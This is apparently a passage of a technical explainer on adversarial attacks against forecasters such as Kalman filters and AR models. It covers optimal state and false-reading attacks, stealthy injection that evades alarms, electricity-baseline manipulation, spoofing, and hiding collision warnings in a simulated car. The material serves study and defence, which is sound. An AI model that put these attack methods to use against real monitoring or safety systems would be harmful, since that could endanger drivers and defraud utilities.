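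Their remedy is a separate filter for each problem. The filter for bad readings caps how far any one reading can move the estimate. With a cap of 2 degrees, a false surprise of 10 moves the river forecast by 1.6 instead of 4, but a real one leaves it 6.4 too low instead of 4. The filter for real changes caps how much of the surprise it attributes to noise. With the same cap, a real surprise of 10 leaves the forecast only 1.6 too low, but a false one leaves it 6.4 too high. *Innovative And Additive Outlier Robust Kalman Filtering With A Robust Particle Filter* (2020) also reports that filters hardened against bad readings respond even less than the ordinary Kalman filter when the process itself jumps.

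A forecaster who knew which attack to expect could choose a better gain. Dee plots the error of an estimate when the prediction and the reading have equal random errors and the prediction is also wrong by one standard deviation. This matches the river after an unexpected push of one degree. The estimate's mean squared error is 2(1 − K)² + K². It is smallest at K = 2/3, where it is 0.67, compared with 0.75 at the usual gain of 0.5. If the extra degree is in the reading instead, the mean squared error is (1 − K)² + 2K², and the best gain is 1/3. Adjusting the gain for one attack therefore increases the error under the other, and even the best gain leaves part of the bias in the estimate.

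### Pushes that arrive after the forecast

In the river example, the push came after Sunday's forecast for Monday but just before Monday's reading. The forecast therefore did not change, but the river was 10 degrees warmer than it would have been, so the error rose by 10 degrees. The errors from the push, starting with that forecast, are 10, 4, 1.6 and 0.64 degrees. No gain can reduce the first error, because the forecaster had no reading that reflected the push when it made that forecast.

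In Chen and Zhu's equations, the forecaster always reads x(t) and issues its forecasts before the push u(t) enters the next state, x(t+1). Pushes can also arrive partway through a longer forecast. If the forecaster predicts Thursday's temperature on Monday, a push that warms the river by 10 degrees on Tuesday raises Thursday's error by 6.4 degrees. The same push on Wednesday raises it by 8, and on Thursday by 10.

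The best time for a push therefore depends on what the adversary wants. In Chen and Zhu's optimal attack, which aims only to steer forecasts, the last push is always zero because the objective penalizes pushes and this one would change the final outcome but none of the forecasts that count. For an adversary who wanted the last forecast to be wrong, that push would be the most effective.

Timing also matters when a state attack lasts several days. If the factory adds 2 degrees every night, the river eventually settles 10 degrees above its normal temperature, since 2 / (1 − 0.8) = 10. A fully trusting forecaster with the right model observes the 10 degrees and forecasts that 8 will remain, but the factory adds another 2 before the outcome arrives. Each forecast is therefore 2 degrees too low for as long as the additions continue. With K = 0.5, the forecasts settle at 3.33 degrees too low.

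### State attacks on a forecaster with the wrong model

So far the forecaster has used the river's true weight, a = 0.8. If it uses a different weight b, a push of u before the reading changes the outcome by au and the forecast by bKu, so the error changes by (a − bK)u. With K = 1 this is (a − b)u, which is zero only if b = a.

For example, the order-1 model fitted to noisy readings has a weight of about 0.52. It has K = 1, but after a push of 10 degrees its forecast rises by 5.2 while the river rises by 8, so the forecast is 2.8 too low. A false reading of 10 makes the forecast 5.2 too high. A filter with the correct weight and a gain of 0.65 would make the same errors on the first day. Training on noisy data partly protects this forecaster against false readings, but it also makes the forecaster underestimate real changes.

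Chen and Zhu's first experiment has a small mismatch of this kind. The process follows x(t+1) = 1 + 0.5x(t), apart from noise and the adversary's pushes, and the forecaster predicts 0.9 + 0.6x(t). Without an attack, the process averages 2. At that state the forecast is 2.1, so the error is −0.1. A push that raises the state to 3 changes the next outcome to 2.5 and the forecast to 2.7, so the error doubles to −0.2. A push that lowers the state to 1 changes both the outcome and the forecast to 1.5, and the error disappears. When the model is wrong, a state attack can therefore make a forecast better or worse, depending on the direction of the push.

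### A constant false offset

Suppose that from Monday on, somebody adds 10 degrees to every reading. The forecast for Tuesday is 4 degrees too high. On Tuesday the false reading is 10 degrees above the truth, the filter already expects 4 of them, and it takes in half of the rest, which makes the forecast for Wednesday 5.6 too high. The shift continues to 6.24 and 6.50 and levels off where each day's loss equals each day's gain:

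shift = 0.4 × shift + 4, so shift = 6.67

The forecast rises by 6.67 degrees instead of the full 10 because the river model keeps pulling it back towards the seasonal average. The river's temperature hasn't changed, so the true forecast error (actual minus forecast) changes by −6.67 degrees.

If the same thermometer supplies the outcome record, the record is also 10 degrees too high. The forecasts are 6.67 degrees too high on average, so anyone who checks them against the record will conclude that they are 10 − 6.67 = 3.33 degrees too low. A forecaster who adds 3.33 degrees to every forecast to correct this raises the true average error to 10 degrees.

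In general, the recorded error from a constant offset o settles at

o(1 − a) / (1 − a(1 − K))

The recorded error is smaller the closer a is to 1. If the river kept all its warmth from day to day, the recorded error would shrink to zero and the forecast would be wrong by the full offset. A higher gain also reduces the recorded error, so the forecaster that gives its readings the most weight looks the least affected by the attack when judged by that error. With K = 1, the river forecaster's recorded error is only 2, while its true error is −8.

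The factory can produce the same recorded errors with real heat. If it warms the river by 10 degrees for Monday and then adds 2 degrees a day to keep it there, the readings and forecasts are the same each day as with the false offset. The recorded errors are the same too, 10, 6, 4.4 and so on down to 3.33, but with real heat 3.33 is also the true error.

Dee's general rule for weather models is that the average gap between observations and predictions equals the observations' bias minus the predictions' bias. You can't tell from this average alone where the bias comes from.

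He also describes an accidental case of a lasting false input in ERA-40, a reconstruction of past weather that combines a forecasting model with historical observations. Someone had applied a faulty correction to data from the NOAA-4 satellite. For 1975 and most of 1976, the gap between the model's predictions and weather-balloon temperatures in the stratosphere, averaged over stations south of 25°N, jumped by about one degree Celsius. The jump was visible because the balloons were a separate record without the satellite's error.

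An adversary can hide a push by subtracting its effect from the readings, as Griffioen, Krogh and Sinopoli describe in *Ensuring Resilience Against Stealthy Attacks on Cyber-Physical Systems* (2022). The recorded error then stays at its normal level however large the true error becomes. A hidden push of 10 degrees doesn't change the forecasts, but it raises the true error of successive forecasts by 8, 6.4 and 5.12 degrees, compared with 4, 1.6 and 0.64 degrees when the push isn't hidden.

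### Several quantities at once

Real forecasters usually track several quantities with several instruments. The state x, the reading y and the attacks u and o are then columns of numbers. A matrix A moves the state forward a day, a matrix C turns the state into readings, and the gain K is a matrix too. Write e(t) for the true state on day t minus the forecast made the day before. Subtracting the filter's equation from the equation of the process gives

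e(t+1) = A(I − KC) e(t) + w(t) + u(t) − AK[v(t) + o(t)]

where I is the identity matrix, which leaves a column unchanged. *Security Metrics of Networked Control Systems under Sensor Attacks (extended preprint)* (2018) uses the same recursion for sensor attacks, with L for AK. All the errors in the river example follow from it with A = 0.8, C = 1 and K = 0.5. A push enters the error in full and with a plus sign, a false reading enters through the gain with a minus sign, and whatever has entered then changes by the factor A(I − KC) each day.

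When the state includes several quantities, fully trusting the readings no longer guarantees accuracy under a state attack. In the paper mill example, one meter measures only the sum of ordinary demand and the mill's short-lived extra load. Suppose that ordinary demand keeps 80 percent of its departure from the average from one day to the next, and that the forecaster attributes half of any surprise to it. The next forecast is then 4 too low if ordinary demand rises by 10, and 4 too high if the mill adds 10 for one day. Attributing more of the surprise to ordinary demand reduces the first error but increases the second. Ruckdeschel and colleagues show that when the instruments cannot detect some part of the state, there are disturbances that no filter can track as they occur.

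### Unstable processes

A process is unstable if its departures from its normal course grow by themselves, as the number of cases does early in an epidemic. If a process multiplies its departure by 1.1 each day and the gain is still 0.5, a push of 10 leaves it 11, 12.1 and 13.3 above normal on the next three days. The one-day forecast error shrinks over those days from 5.5 to 3.0 to 1.7, because new readings correct the forecast faster than the departure grows. A single false reading causes an error of the opposite sign that shrinks at the same rate. But a 30-day forecast made on the day of the attack is wrong by about 87, because no later reading can correct it.

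A constant offset of 10 still has a limited effect, although the forecast shift settles at 12.2, more than the offset itself. The error can grow without limit if the adversary adjusts the false readings to the forecast. Stafström and colleagues consider an adversary who replaces each reading with the forecaster's own expectation plus a small number r, chosen to stay below the alarm threshold. The filter then receives no information about the process. In the notation for a single quantity, the error follows

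e(t+1) = a e(t) + w(t) − aKr(t)

The factor is now a instead of a(1 − K), since untampered readings no longer correct the mistakes. With r = 1 every day, the river forecast drifts until it is 2 degrees too high and stays there, apart from noise. For the process with a = 1.1, the forecast is 0.55 too high after one day, 8.8 after ten and 90 after thirty. The false readings move away from the truth along with the forecast, so the surprise is never more than 1.

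Mo and Sinopoli (2010), in *False data injection attacks in control systems*, gave a necessary and sufficient condition for an adversary to destabilise a system with a Kalman filter in this way without being detected. (According to Mo's website, one of the published proofs is wrong but the theorem is correct; the site links to a new proof.) Khazraei and Pajic (2020), in *Attack-Resilient State Estimation with Intermittent Data Authentication*, summarise the condition as requiring that the process be unstable and that the falsified instruments respond to its unstable parts. The river has no unstable part, so it meets neither requirement for unlimited error.

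The Kalman filter has this protection, but some other estimators do not. Khazraei and Pajic study estimators that work out the state afresh from a short window of readings, assuming that the adversary has falsified as few instruments as possible. With some alarm systems, undetected false readings can push these estimates arbitrarily far from the truth even when the process is stable.

The forecaster itself can also be unstable. For a simplified version of the neural forecaster Spacetime, Anand and Pappas derive limits on how far a false input of fixed size can shift the forecast. If the part of the network that feeds its predictions back into itself is unstable, the limit grows exponentially with the forecast's length. In small linear predictors they trained on a noisy sine wave, the error an attack could cause rose with the forecast's length. But the feedback in those predictors multiplied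 a disturbance by between 0.998 and 1.003 at each step, very close to 1, the boundary between stable and unstable. The experiment therefore supports the claim that longer forecasts are more vulnerable, but it doesn't test whether the error grows exponentially.

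## Computing the optimal state attack

So far the size of each push has been arbitrary. An adversary who wants a particular forecast has to decide how hard to push and when. Chen and Zhu (AAAI 2020) show how to calculate the sequence of pushes that takes the least effort when the adversary knows both the process and the forecaster. They also give approximate methods for nonlinear processes and for an adversary who has to learn the models first.

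### Targets, weights and prices

The process is a single number, such as the river's temperature. Each day, after the forecaster has issued AR forecasts for one or more later dates, the adversary sees the state and chooses a push for the next day. The adversary has a target for each forecast and wants to minimise the expected value of

sum of [weight × (forecast − target)²] + sum of [λ × push²]

The weights determine which forecasts matter, and λ sets the penalty for pushing. At λ = 0.36, a push of one degree carries the same penalty as missing a target by 0.6 degrees. Because the formula squares the pushes, one push of two degrees carries twice the total penalty of two pushes of one degree, so the adversary has a reason to spread the effort over several days.

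### Two nights on the river

Suppose the river has a perfect thermometer and the forecaster knows that 80 percent of any warmth remains the next day. The river starts at its seasonal average, with no natural pushes for now. A factory wants Monday's forecast for Tuesday and Tuesday's forecast for Wednesday both to be 4 degrees above average. It can warm the river on Sunday night and on Monday night, with a penalty of 0.36 per squared degree. A push on Tuesday night would come too late to affect either forecast.

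A short-sighted factory would think only about Monday's forecast on Sunday night. It would choose the push u₁ that minimises

(0.8u₁ − 4)² + 0.36u₁²

which is 3.2 degrees. But 2.56 of those degrees will still be in the river on Tuesday, where they raise the second forecast at no extra cost. Today's push shapes tomorrow's state, and this makes the attack a problem of control, which the factory can solve by starting from the last night and working backwards.

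On Monday night, the factory sees a river at some temperature x. Without a push it will be at 0.8x on Tuesday, and the forecast reaches its target only if Tuesday's temperature is 5, since 0.8 × 5 = 4. At this price, the best push closes 64 percent of the gap:

u₂ = 0.64 × (5 − 0.8x)

The cost of the remaining miss and the push together is then 0.2304 × (5 − 0.8x)². On Sunday night the factory adds this future cost to the cost of the first day. Monday's temperature x will equal u₁, so the total is

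(0.8u₁ − 4)² + 0.36u₁² + 0.2304 × (5 − 0.8u₁)²

The minimum is at u₁ = 3.59, and the formula for Monday night then gives u₂ = 1.36.

| | Sunday night's push | Monday night's push | Monday's forecast | Tuesday's forecast | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 32 |
| Short-sighted | 3.2 | 1.56 | 2.56 | 3.30 | 7.13 |
| Optimal | 3.59 | 1.36 | 2.87 | 3.39 | 6.96 |

Planning saves only about 2 percent here. Both factories stop short of the target because the last fraction of a degree would cost more than it is worth to them. If pushes were free, both would warm the river by 5 degrees and then by 1, and reach the target exactly.

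The optimal attack leaves the forecaster fairly accurate. The river is at 4.23 on Tuesday and the forecast was 2.87, so the error is 1.36, the size of Monday night's push. Wednesday's forecast has no error.

### The linear-quadratic regulator

Control engineers call this kind of solution a linear-quadratic regulator (LQR), because the process is linear and the costs are quadratic. For a process with one number, it has a simple form. From any day on, the lowest cost the adversary can still achieve is S × (x − m)² plus a constant. Here m is the state the adversary would most like to see that day, and S measures how quickly the cost rises away from it. If S and m belong to tomorrow and x is today's state, the best push is

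push = S / (S + λ) × (m − ax)

The process is heading for ax by itself, and the push closes a fixed share of the gap between that and m. On the last day that matters, S = qb² and m = τ/b, where b is the forecaster's weight, q is the importance of the forecast and τ is its target. To step back one day, the adversary computes

L = λS / (S + λ)

S for today = qb² + a²L

m for today = (qbτ + amL) / (S for today)

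For the river, Tuesday has S = 0.64 and m = 5. Stepping back gives S = 0.787 and m = 5.23 for Monday. The ideal temperature for Monday is a little above 5 because some of the warmth will also be useful on Tuesday. The share is 0.787 / (0.787 + 0.36) = 0.686, and multiplying it by 5.23 gives 3.59, as before.

The share S / (S + λ) has the same form as the Kalman gain, P / (P + R), with the penalty on pushing, λ, in place of the thermometer's noise variance, R. The recursion for S also matches the one for the filter's error variance, P, but runs backwards in time. Kalman described this correspondence between estimation and control in his 1960 paper.

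As with the filter, the adversary can do most of the computation in advance, because S and m don't depend on any temperatures. This produces a rule that gives the best push for any state. If cold weather cools the river by one degree on Sunday night, Monday's temperature is 2.59 instead of 3.59, and the rule raises the second push from 1.36 to 1.87. Natural pushes increase the expected cost but don't change the rule.

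An AR process of higher order needs columns and matrices. Let x hold the number 1 and the recent values, let A move the column forward a step, let B pick out the entry that the push changes, and let F turn the column into forecasts. (The superscript T swaps rows and columns.) With Q for the weights, and S and g taken from the following step, Chen and Zhu's policy is

u = −Bᵀ(SAx + g) / (λ + BᵀSB)

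and the step backwards is

new S = FᵀQF + AᵀSA − AᵀSB BᵀSA / (λ + BᵀSB)

new g = −FᵀQτ + Aᵀg − AᵀSB Bᵀg / (λ + BᵀSB)

The equation for S is a Riccati equation, and a computer solves it with a few matrix multiplications per step.

### Nonlinear processes and unknown models

The recursion requires a linear process. An economy, for example, may follow one rule in a boom and another when recovering from a slump. The remaining cost is then no longer a parabola, and there is usually no formula for the best push. In such cases Chen and Zhu use model predictive control (MPC). The adversary predicts the process some steps ahead with the noise set to its average, searches numerically for the best sequence of pushes, and carries out only the first. At the next step it observes the actual result and plans again from there. The solution is not guaranteed to be optimal, but the adversary can use each new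 observation to correct earlier mispredictions.

Zhu and others in the same university department later applied MPC to false readings. In *Sequential Attacks on Kalman Filter-based Forward Collision Warning Systems*, Ma, Sharp and colleagues (2020) simulated a car whose warning light depends on a Kalman filter. The attack changed the warning as intended when it had 25 steps (1.25 seconds) of preparation before the target moment, but failed without preparation. Planning is useful there because the filter's estimates depend on earlier readings.

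An adversary who doesn't know the models can estimate them first, a step engineers call system identification. On the river, the adversary could warm the water by various amounts over several weeks, record the temperature before and after each push, and fit a line whose slope estimates the 0.8. A second line, fitted to the published forecasts, estimates the forecaster's weight. Chen and Zhu combine system identification with MPC in this black-box setting.

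*An Optimal Control View of Adversarial Machine Learning*, an earlier and more general paper, states that such methods require the adversary to be able to probe the system. For a state attacker, each deliberate probe changes the actual state, which takes effort and risks attracting attention.

### Experiments on simulated processes

Chen and Zhu compare the optimal attack with a greedy one, which chooses each push only for its immediate effect. In a test with an AR model of order 3, the mean cost over 50 trials was 133.9 without an attack and 11.5 with the optimal attack. The greedy attack had a mean cost of 1,492, about eleven times the cost without an attack.

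The order-2 model from the first section, with weights 0.5 and −0.6, shows how a greedy attack can go wrong. Suppose the process starts at zero, pushes carry almost no penalty, and the adversary wants every one-day forecast to be 1. On the first day, raising the state to 2 is enough, because 0.5 × 2 = 1. The next day, that 2 has weight −0.6 and lowers the forecast by 1.2, so the adversary has to raise the state to 4.4. The next two states have to be 7.28 and about 10.7. Every forecast hits its target, but each state has to be 2 plus 1.2 times the previous one, so the pushes grow without limit even though the process is stable when left alone.

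An adversary who looks ahead would take into account those later pushes that the first one makes necessary, and would accept missing the target. The weights in Chen and Zhu's test also make the greedy attack grow by a factor of about 1.2 per step, so the figure of 1,492 would have been higher in a longer experiment.

A greedy attack can do almost as well as a planned one. With a nonlinear model of growth in US gross national product (GNP), the cost was 6.87 × 10⁻⁴ without an attack, 3.03 × 10⁻⁴ with MPC and 3.23 × 10⁻⁴ with the greedy attack. (The numbers are small because growth rates are small fractions and the cost squares them.) The cost with MPC was only 6 percent lower than with the greedy attack, and was still 44 percent of the cost without an attack. How much planning an adversary needs can therefore vary between processes, depending on how past values feed into later ones.

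In the black-box test, where the adversary did not know the models, the mean cost over 100 trials was 4.20, almost three times the 1.43 for an adversary who knew everything. The black-box attack is easier in Alfeld and colleagues' example, where three forecasts reveal an order-2 model exactly, because the adversary only has to learn a noise-free forecasting formula. A state attacker also has to learn how the process responds to pushes.

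All of these processes were simulated. The GNP test shows how a forecaster would respond if someone could alter US economic growth as easily as the test assumes, but it doesn't show that anyone could.

### Electricity customers who raise their own baselines

Some electricity customers can make such pushes and have a financial reason to do so. In demand response programmes, a utility pays customers to use less power when the grid is under strain. The payment depends on a baseline, which is a forecast of what the customer would otherwise have used. According to *Analysis and Evaluation of Baseline Manipulation in Demand Response Programs* (Wang and Tang, 2020), California's grid operator averages the customer's use over the last ten ordinary weekdays. This is an AR forecast with ten weights of 0.1, so a customer who uses 10 extra kilowatt-hours in the relevant hour of one ordinary weekday raises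 the baseline by 1 kilowatt-hour until that day drops out of the average.

The extra consumption is real and the meter records it correctly, as with the paper mill. Wang and Tang give the example of customers who turned on all the lights in a stadium during the day to increase their rebates.

They solve the customer's problem backwards in time, as Chen and Zhu do, but with money in place of an abstract penalty. The customer has no target forecast and wants only the largest payoff. They prove that the best plan is to use at least as much power as normal on ordinary days and no more than normal on days when the utility asks for a reduction. The cost of using extra power resembles Chen and Zhu's quadratic penalty, because a customer who already uses the amount that suits them best loses almost nothing by using slightly more, and the loss then grows faster than the extra consumption.

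Wang and Tang's simulation used consumption data from one apartment over 93 days, with a reduction requested on about 30 percent of those days. Higher rebates led to more manipulation. There was almost no manipulation when the rebate was half the retail price and the baseline was the average of all of the last seven ordinary days.

A home battery can raise a demand response baseline without the household changing its other electricity use. *Model Predictive Control-Based Battery Scheduling and Incentives to Manipulate Demand Response Baselines* (Ellman and Xiao, 2019) simulated a home in Honolulu with solar panels and a battery whose controller used model predictive control to minimise the bill. Without the programme, the home drew about 0.1 kilowatts between 5 and 9 p.m. When the programme paid $10 per kilowatt each month, the home drew 4.8 kilowatts in those hours on ordinary days and sent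 1.7 kilowatts back to the grid on event days. The utility would have measured a reduction of about 6.4 kilowatts, but 73 percent of it came from the raised baseline. At the minimum payment of $2, the share was 66 percent.

Ellman and Xiao point out that customers might do this without knowing it, since the controller only has to minimize the bill. In their tests on one-week cases, which were short enough to solve exactly, a controller that planned four days ahead came within 0.02 percent of the lowest possible cost, and one that planned two days ahead came within about 3 percent.

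These results come from simulated customers, but Ellman and Xiao cite randomised trials and legal settlements as evidence that real customers may manipulate baselines. *A Generalized Synthetic Control Method for Baseline Estimation in Demand Response Services* (2026) still lists deliberate load shifting among the risks of inaccurate baselines.

### Orders that stay in the market

Stock traders can also change the data that other people's forecasters use. *Adversarial Attacks on Machine Learning Systems for High-Frequency Trading* (Goldblum, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2020) studies models that predict a price ten seconds ahead from the order book, the exchange's list of offers to buy and sell. An adversary's order stays in the book until someone trades at that price, so its effect persists, like the factory's heat, and the simulation must track it. The rest of the book follows historical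 data, so other traders don't react to the false demand, although some would in a real market.

Goldblum and colleagues look for one pattern of orders that works across many possible market movements, rather than a rule that responds to each new state, because the adversary can't know which movement will occur. They measure the pattern's size in money as well as in shares. Their search led them to rediscover forms of spoofing, which means placing orders to fake supply or demand and has been illegal in the United States since 2010. Their models were weak forecasters, though, with 34 to 37 percent accuracy on a three-way choice where guessing would be right 33 percent of the time.

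### Detection and other goals

Chen and Zhu's forecaster has no alarm, and only the penalty λ keeps the pushes small. *Balancing detectability and performance of attacks on the control channel* (2021) replaces this penalty with a measure of how much statistical evidence the attack leaves. For a planned push of u degrees on the river, where natural pushes have variance 0.68, the measure is u² / (2 × 0.68), or 0.74u². A quadratic penalty can therefore represent the risk of detection, provided that the monitor has access to the true state and a correct model of the river's normal behaviour.

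Evidence of an attack adds up from night to night. A single push of half a degree typically multiplies the odds of an attack by only 1.2, but thirty in a row multiply them by about 250. *Adversarial attacks against Bayesian forecasting dynamic models* (2021) contains a similar objection to limiting only the size of changes, because even slight changes can be easy to detect if they always go in the same direction. An adversary who steers a forecast towards a constant target usually makes such changes.

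Neither paper solves Chen and Zhu's problem with an alarm added. The adversary in the detectability paper wants to drive the state far from normal and has no target forecasts, while the one in the Bayesian paper falsifies data. Anand and Pappas include an alarm and require that the attack not raise its false alarm rate. But their adversary also falsifies readings, and it tries to maximize the prediction error.

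An attacker who maximises damage may have no optimal attack. In *Deception Against Data-Driven Linear-Quadratic Control* (2025), the adversary is rewarded for disturbing a process and receives a quadratic penalty for the size of the attack, and a solution exists only if the penalty is above a threshold. The river example has a similar threshold, because a push of u degrees after the forecast adds u² to the expected squared error and carries a penalty of λu². If λ is below 1, a bigger push is always better, so there is no optimum. A steering attack doesn't have this problem, because overshooting the target also counts as a miss.

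Chen and Zhu also assume that the forecaster never changes its model in response to the attack. *An Optimal Control View of Adversarial Machine Learning* calls research on adversarial learning "largely non-game theoretic" and suggests limiting the adversary's control over the learner as a general defence. A river forecaster could do this by lowering its gain, but it would then follow real changes less closely. Halving the gain from 1 to 0.5 doubles the push needed for a given forecast shift, which quadruples the attacker's penalty if that penalty is proportional to the square of the push.

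## Computing the optimal observation attack

Falsifying readings doesn't change the river, so the adversary doesn't have to account for how the river would respond. If the forecaster uses an AR model and the recent readings are already in a file, a single calculation gives the best falsification. Alfeld and colleagues published this calculation in 2016, using the hacker with a botnet, the gas trader and the paper mill as examples.

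### Targets and budgets

The forecaster predicts the next h days from the last d readings, and the adversary adds a number to each reading beforehand. Write δ for the column of added numbers, f for the forecasts without an attack and τ for the targets. An AR forecast is linear in its inputs, so a table G can hold the effect of one falsified unit in each reading on each forecast. The forecasts under attack are f + Gδ, and the adversary minimises

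(f + Gδ − τ)ᵀ W (f + Gδ − τ)

where W gives the importance of each day. If W has only diagonal entries, this is the sum of weight × (forecast − target)², as in the state attack.

The adversary's budget can take several forms. A botnet can make only so many false visits a day and can't remove real ones, so each δ must lie between 0 and a fixed limit (a per-step budget). A trader with a store of gas can spread it over the past days in any way, but the additions can't exceed the store (a total budget). The paper mill has no fixed limit, but large changes cost it disproportionately more, which Alfeld and colleagues approximate with a quadratic penalty, λδᵀHδ. With this penalty the answer has a formula:

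δ = (GᵀWG + λH)⁻¹ GᵀW(τ − f)

The other two budgets need a computer, but standard software can handle them because the problem is convex. This means that the quantity being minimized is shaped like a single bowl, and that any mixture of two permitted falsifications is also permitted. A search that keeps moving downhill therefore can't get stuck at a solution that is only better than those near it.

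This calculation requires only the forecaster's weights and the d readings, not an equation for the process as in the state attack. The observation attack works equally well if the weights describe the process badly.

### A worked week

In the example with weights 0.5 and −0.6, Monday's value of 1 and Tuesday's value of 2 lead to forecasts of 0.4, −1 and −0.74. Written in terms of the two readings, the forecasts are

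Wednesday = 0.5 × Tuesday − 0.6 × Monday

Thursday = −0.35 × Tuesday − 0.3 × Monday

Friday = −0.475 × Tuesday + 0.21 × Monday

If the adversary changes Tuesday's reading from 2 to 3, the forecasts become 0.9, −1.35 and −1.215. Wednesday's forecast rises and the other two fall. To raise all three, the adversary has to lower both readings. Lowering Monday's by 1.5 and Tuesday's by 1 raises the forecasts by 0.4, 0.8 and 0.16.

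The form of the budget affects which readings the adversary changes. Suppose the adversary wants only to move Friday's forecast from −0.74 to 0. The table shows the smallest attack that does this under each kind of budget, if the adversary can both raise and lower readings.

| What the adversary keeps small | Monday's figure (true value 1) | Tuesday's figure (true value 2) |
|---|---|---|
| The largest single change | 2.08 | 0.92 |
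| The total of the changes | 1 | 0.44 |
| The sum of their squares | 1.58 | 0.70 |

With a total budget, the adversary uses the whole budget on Tuesday, which has more than twice Monday's effect on Friday's forecast. With a per-step budget, the adversary does best by changing both days by the same amount. An adversary who can only add, like the one with the botnet, has to leave Tuesday unchanged and raise Monday by 3.52.

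Some targets are out of reach whatever the adversary's budget, because two readings can't control three forecasts independently. Alfeld and colleagues give the example of a target of 1 for Wednesday, 10 for Thursday and 10 for Friday. The adversary can get the first two values by reporting about −14.9 for Monday and −15.8 for Tuesday. But the forecaster calculates Friday's value from the Wednesday and Thursday forecasts, which gives 0.5 × 10 − 0.6 × 1 = 4.4 instead of 10.

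If all three days matter equally, the closest forecasts the adversary can produce are −1.09, 11.74 and 6.52. These miss every target, but their total squared distance from the targets is 19.5 instead of 31.4. Alfeld and colleagues call this unavoidable gap the adversary's "disappointment".

### Tests on simulated series and gas prices

Alfeld and colleagues compared the optimal attack with two simpler ones. The random attack tries 100 falsifications and keeps the best. The greedy attack chooses the best change to the latest reading, then to the one before it, and so on. It starts with the latest reading because that reading directly enters the most forecasts.

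They first drew four random stable models of order 5 and gave each 1,000 random targets for the next seven days, with a limit of 1/3 on the change to any reading. The optimal attack necessarily did best on every model, but its lead varied and was sometimes small. The greedy attack beat the random attack on one model and lost to it on another. In a broader test with 1,000 models and one target each, the greedy and random attacks both did considerably worse than the optimal one, and greedy did slightly better than random.

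A greedy observation attack can't backfire as badly as the greedy state attack whose loss was eleven times that of doing nothing. The observation attacker already has all the readings and can leave any of them unchanged, so each step either reduces the miss or keeps it the same.

The gas test used US natural gas prices from 2014 and an order-5 model fitted to them. One adversary wanted the ten-day forecast to peak at 0.15 above the average price on the fifth and tenth days, and another wanted dips of the same size. Both had a total budget of 0.1 and could raise past figures but not lower them. The first adversary came very close to the best achievable forecast and produced both peaks. The second produced the later dip but largely missed the earlier one. The model could have produced the earlier dip, but only with changes that the budget did not allow.

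This result shows how sensitive a fitted model is, but it doesn't show that anyone could carry out the attack. The test falsified the market price itself, which a forecaster can easily check. It didn't include the stocks and demand figures from the trader example, which are harder to verify.

Alfeld and colleagues also varied the limit on each change from 0 to 0.5 in the gas model. The greedy attack was close to optimal even with loose limits, and the difference shrank as the limits tightened. An adversary limited to small changes therefore gains little from computing the optimal attack.

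### The same forecast by either route

In the two-night river example, a factory wanted forecasts of 4 degrees on Monday and Tuesday, and its pushes had a price of 0.36 per squared degree. Its best pushes were 3.59 and 1.36, and its total cost was 6.96. Suppose a hacker wants the same two forecasts, pays the same price for false readings, and faces the same fully trusting forecaster.

The hacker's two days are separate problems, so the best attack adds 3.2 degrees to the thermometer reading each day, the same as the short-sighted factory's first push. The minimum objective value is 5.76 for each day, or 11.52 in total. The factory's total is lower because 2.87 of its first 3.59 degrees are still in the river on Tuesday. The hacker's 3.2 degrees were never in the river, so the hacker has to add all of them again on Tuesday.

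The two prices need not be equal. If a false reading costs p per squared degree, the hacker's two-day total is 32p / (0.64 + p). This equals the factory's total of 6.96 when p is 0.178, about half the price of a push, so false readings are cheaper when p is below that value.

The longer the adversary wants to keep the forecast raised, the lower that threshold becomes. To keep the next day's forecast exactly 4 degrees higher for five days, the factory needs pushes of 5, 1, 1, 1 and 1, while the hacker needs a false reading of 5 every day. The last column below gives the price of a false reading, as a fraction of the price of a push, at which the two attacks cost the same.

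| Days held | Sum of squared pushes | Sum of squared false readings | Break-even price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 25 | 1 |
| 2 | 26 | 50 | 0.52 |
| 5 | 29 | 125 | 0.23 |
| 30 | 54 | 750 | 0.07 |

For very long attacks, the break-even price approaches (1 − a)², which is 0.04 for the river. If the river kept 95 percent of its warmth each day, this limit would be 0.0025. If the cost were proportional to the size of the change instead of its square, the five-day totals would be 9 and 25, and the break-even price would be 0.36.

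In practice, false readings may well cost less than any of these prices. Someone who can edit one entry in a data file can usually edit thirty, and typing in an extra 5 degrees is no more work than typing in 1. The difficulty is mostly in getting access and not being caught, whereas producing real warmth takes fuel every time. How long a push lasts matters most when each falsification takes separate effort, such as tampering with an instrument again each day.

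### Forecasters that remember false readings

A fully trusting order-1 forecaster forgets a false reading as soon as the next one arrives. The Kalman filter with a gain of 0.5 doesn't, because 40 percent of any forecast shift carries over to the next day. To hold its forecast 4 degrees higher for five days, the hacker needs false readings of 10, 6, 6, 6 and 6. The factory has to produce the same readings with real water, which takes pushes of 10, −2, 1.2, 1.2 and 1.2. (The river keeps 8 of the first 10 degrees, which is 2 more than the second day requires.)

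The sums of squares are now 244 for the hacker and 108 for the factory, so both attacks must now be larger. But the break-even price has risen from 0.23 to 0.44, because the filter retains part of past readings and a false reading therefore has some of the lasting effect that a push to the river has.

A longer AR window has a similar effect, except that the false reading drops out abruptly instead of fading. In the model with weights 0.5 and −0.6, an extra unit on Tuesday raises Wednesday's forecast by 0.5. The forecaster receives a genuine reading on Wednesday, but Tuesday's reading is still in the window, and its extra unit lowers Thursday's forecast by 0.6. Tuesday's reading is no longer in the window when the forecaster computes Friday's forecast.

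This after-effect matters less to an adversary who can revise old entries. If the adversary can falsify each reading only once, keeping this model's next-day forecast at 1 requires larger and larger readings, as in the greedy state attack. An adversary with access to the whole file can instead set the latest reading to 2 and the previous one to 0 every day, so the falsifications never grow.

When the readings arrive one at a time and the adversary can't change earlier ones, the observation attack becomes a control problem too, in which the adversary steers the forecaster's estimate. *INTARG* (2026) studies a version in which the adversary sees only a short buffer of recent electricity data and chooses which moments to attack.

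Ma and colleagues simulated a collision-warning system in which a Kalman filter combined camera and radar readings to estimate the distance and speed of the car in front. A fixed rule turned the estimate into a green, yellow or red light. The adversary could falsify only the camera readings and learned each true reading only when it arrived.

In one scenario, a car was closing on another at 10 metres per second, and the adversary wanted to hide the first half-second, or ten time steps, of red warnings. With at least 1.25 seconds of preparation, the attack hid all ten. Without preparation, one red warning still appeared, and the effort, measured as the sum of the squared changes, was about 60 percent higher. Ma and colleagues calculated that a half-second delay would leave the driver 9.6 metres to brake when the car needed 12.8.

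In the other scenario there was no danger, and the adversary wanted false red lights to make the driver brake in front of a car following closely behind. Without preparation, the attack missed the first three steps, which was too many to cause the collision, but with 1.25 seconds to prepare it missed only one.

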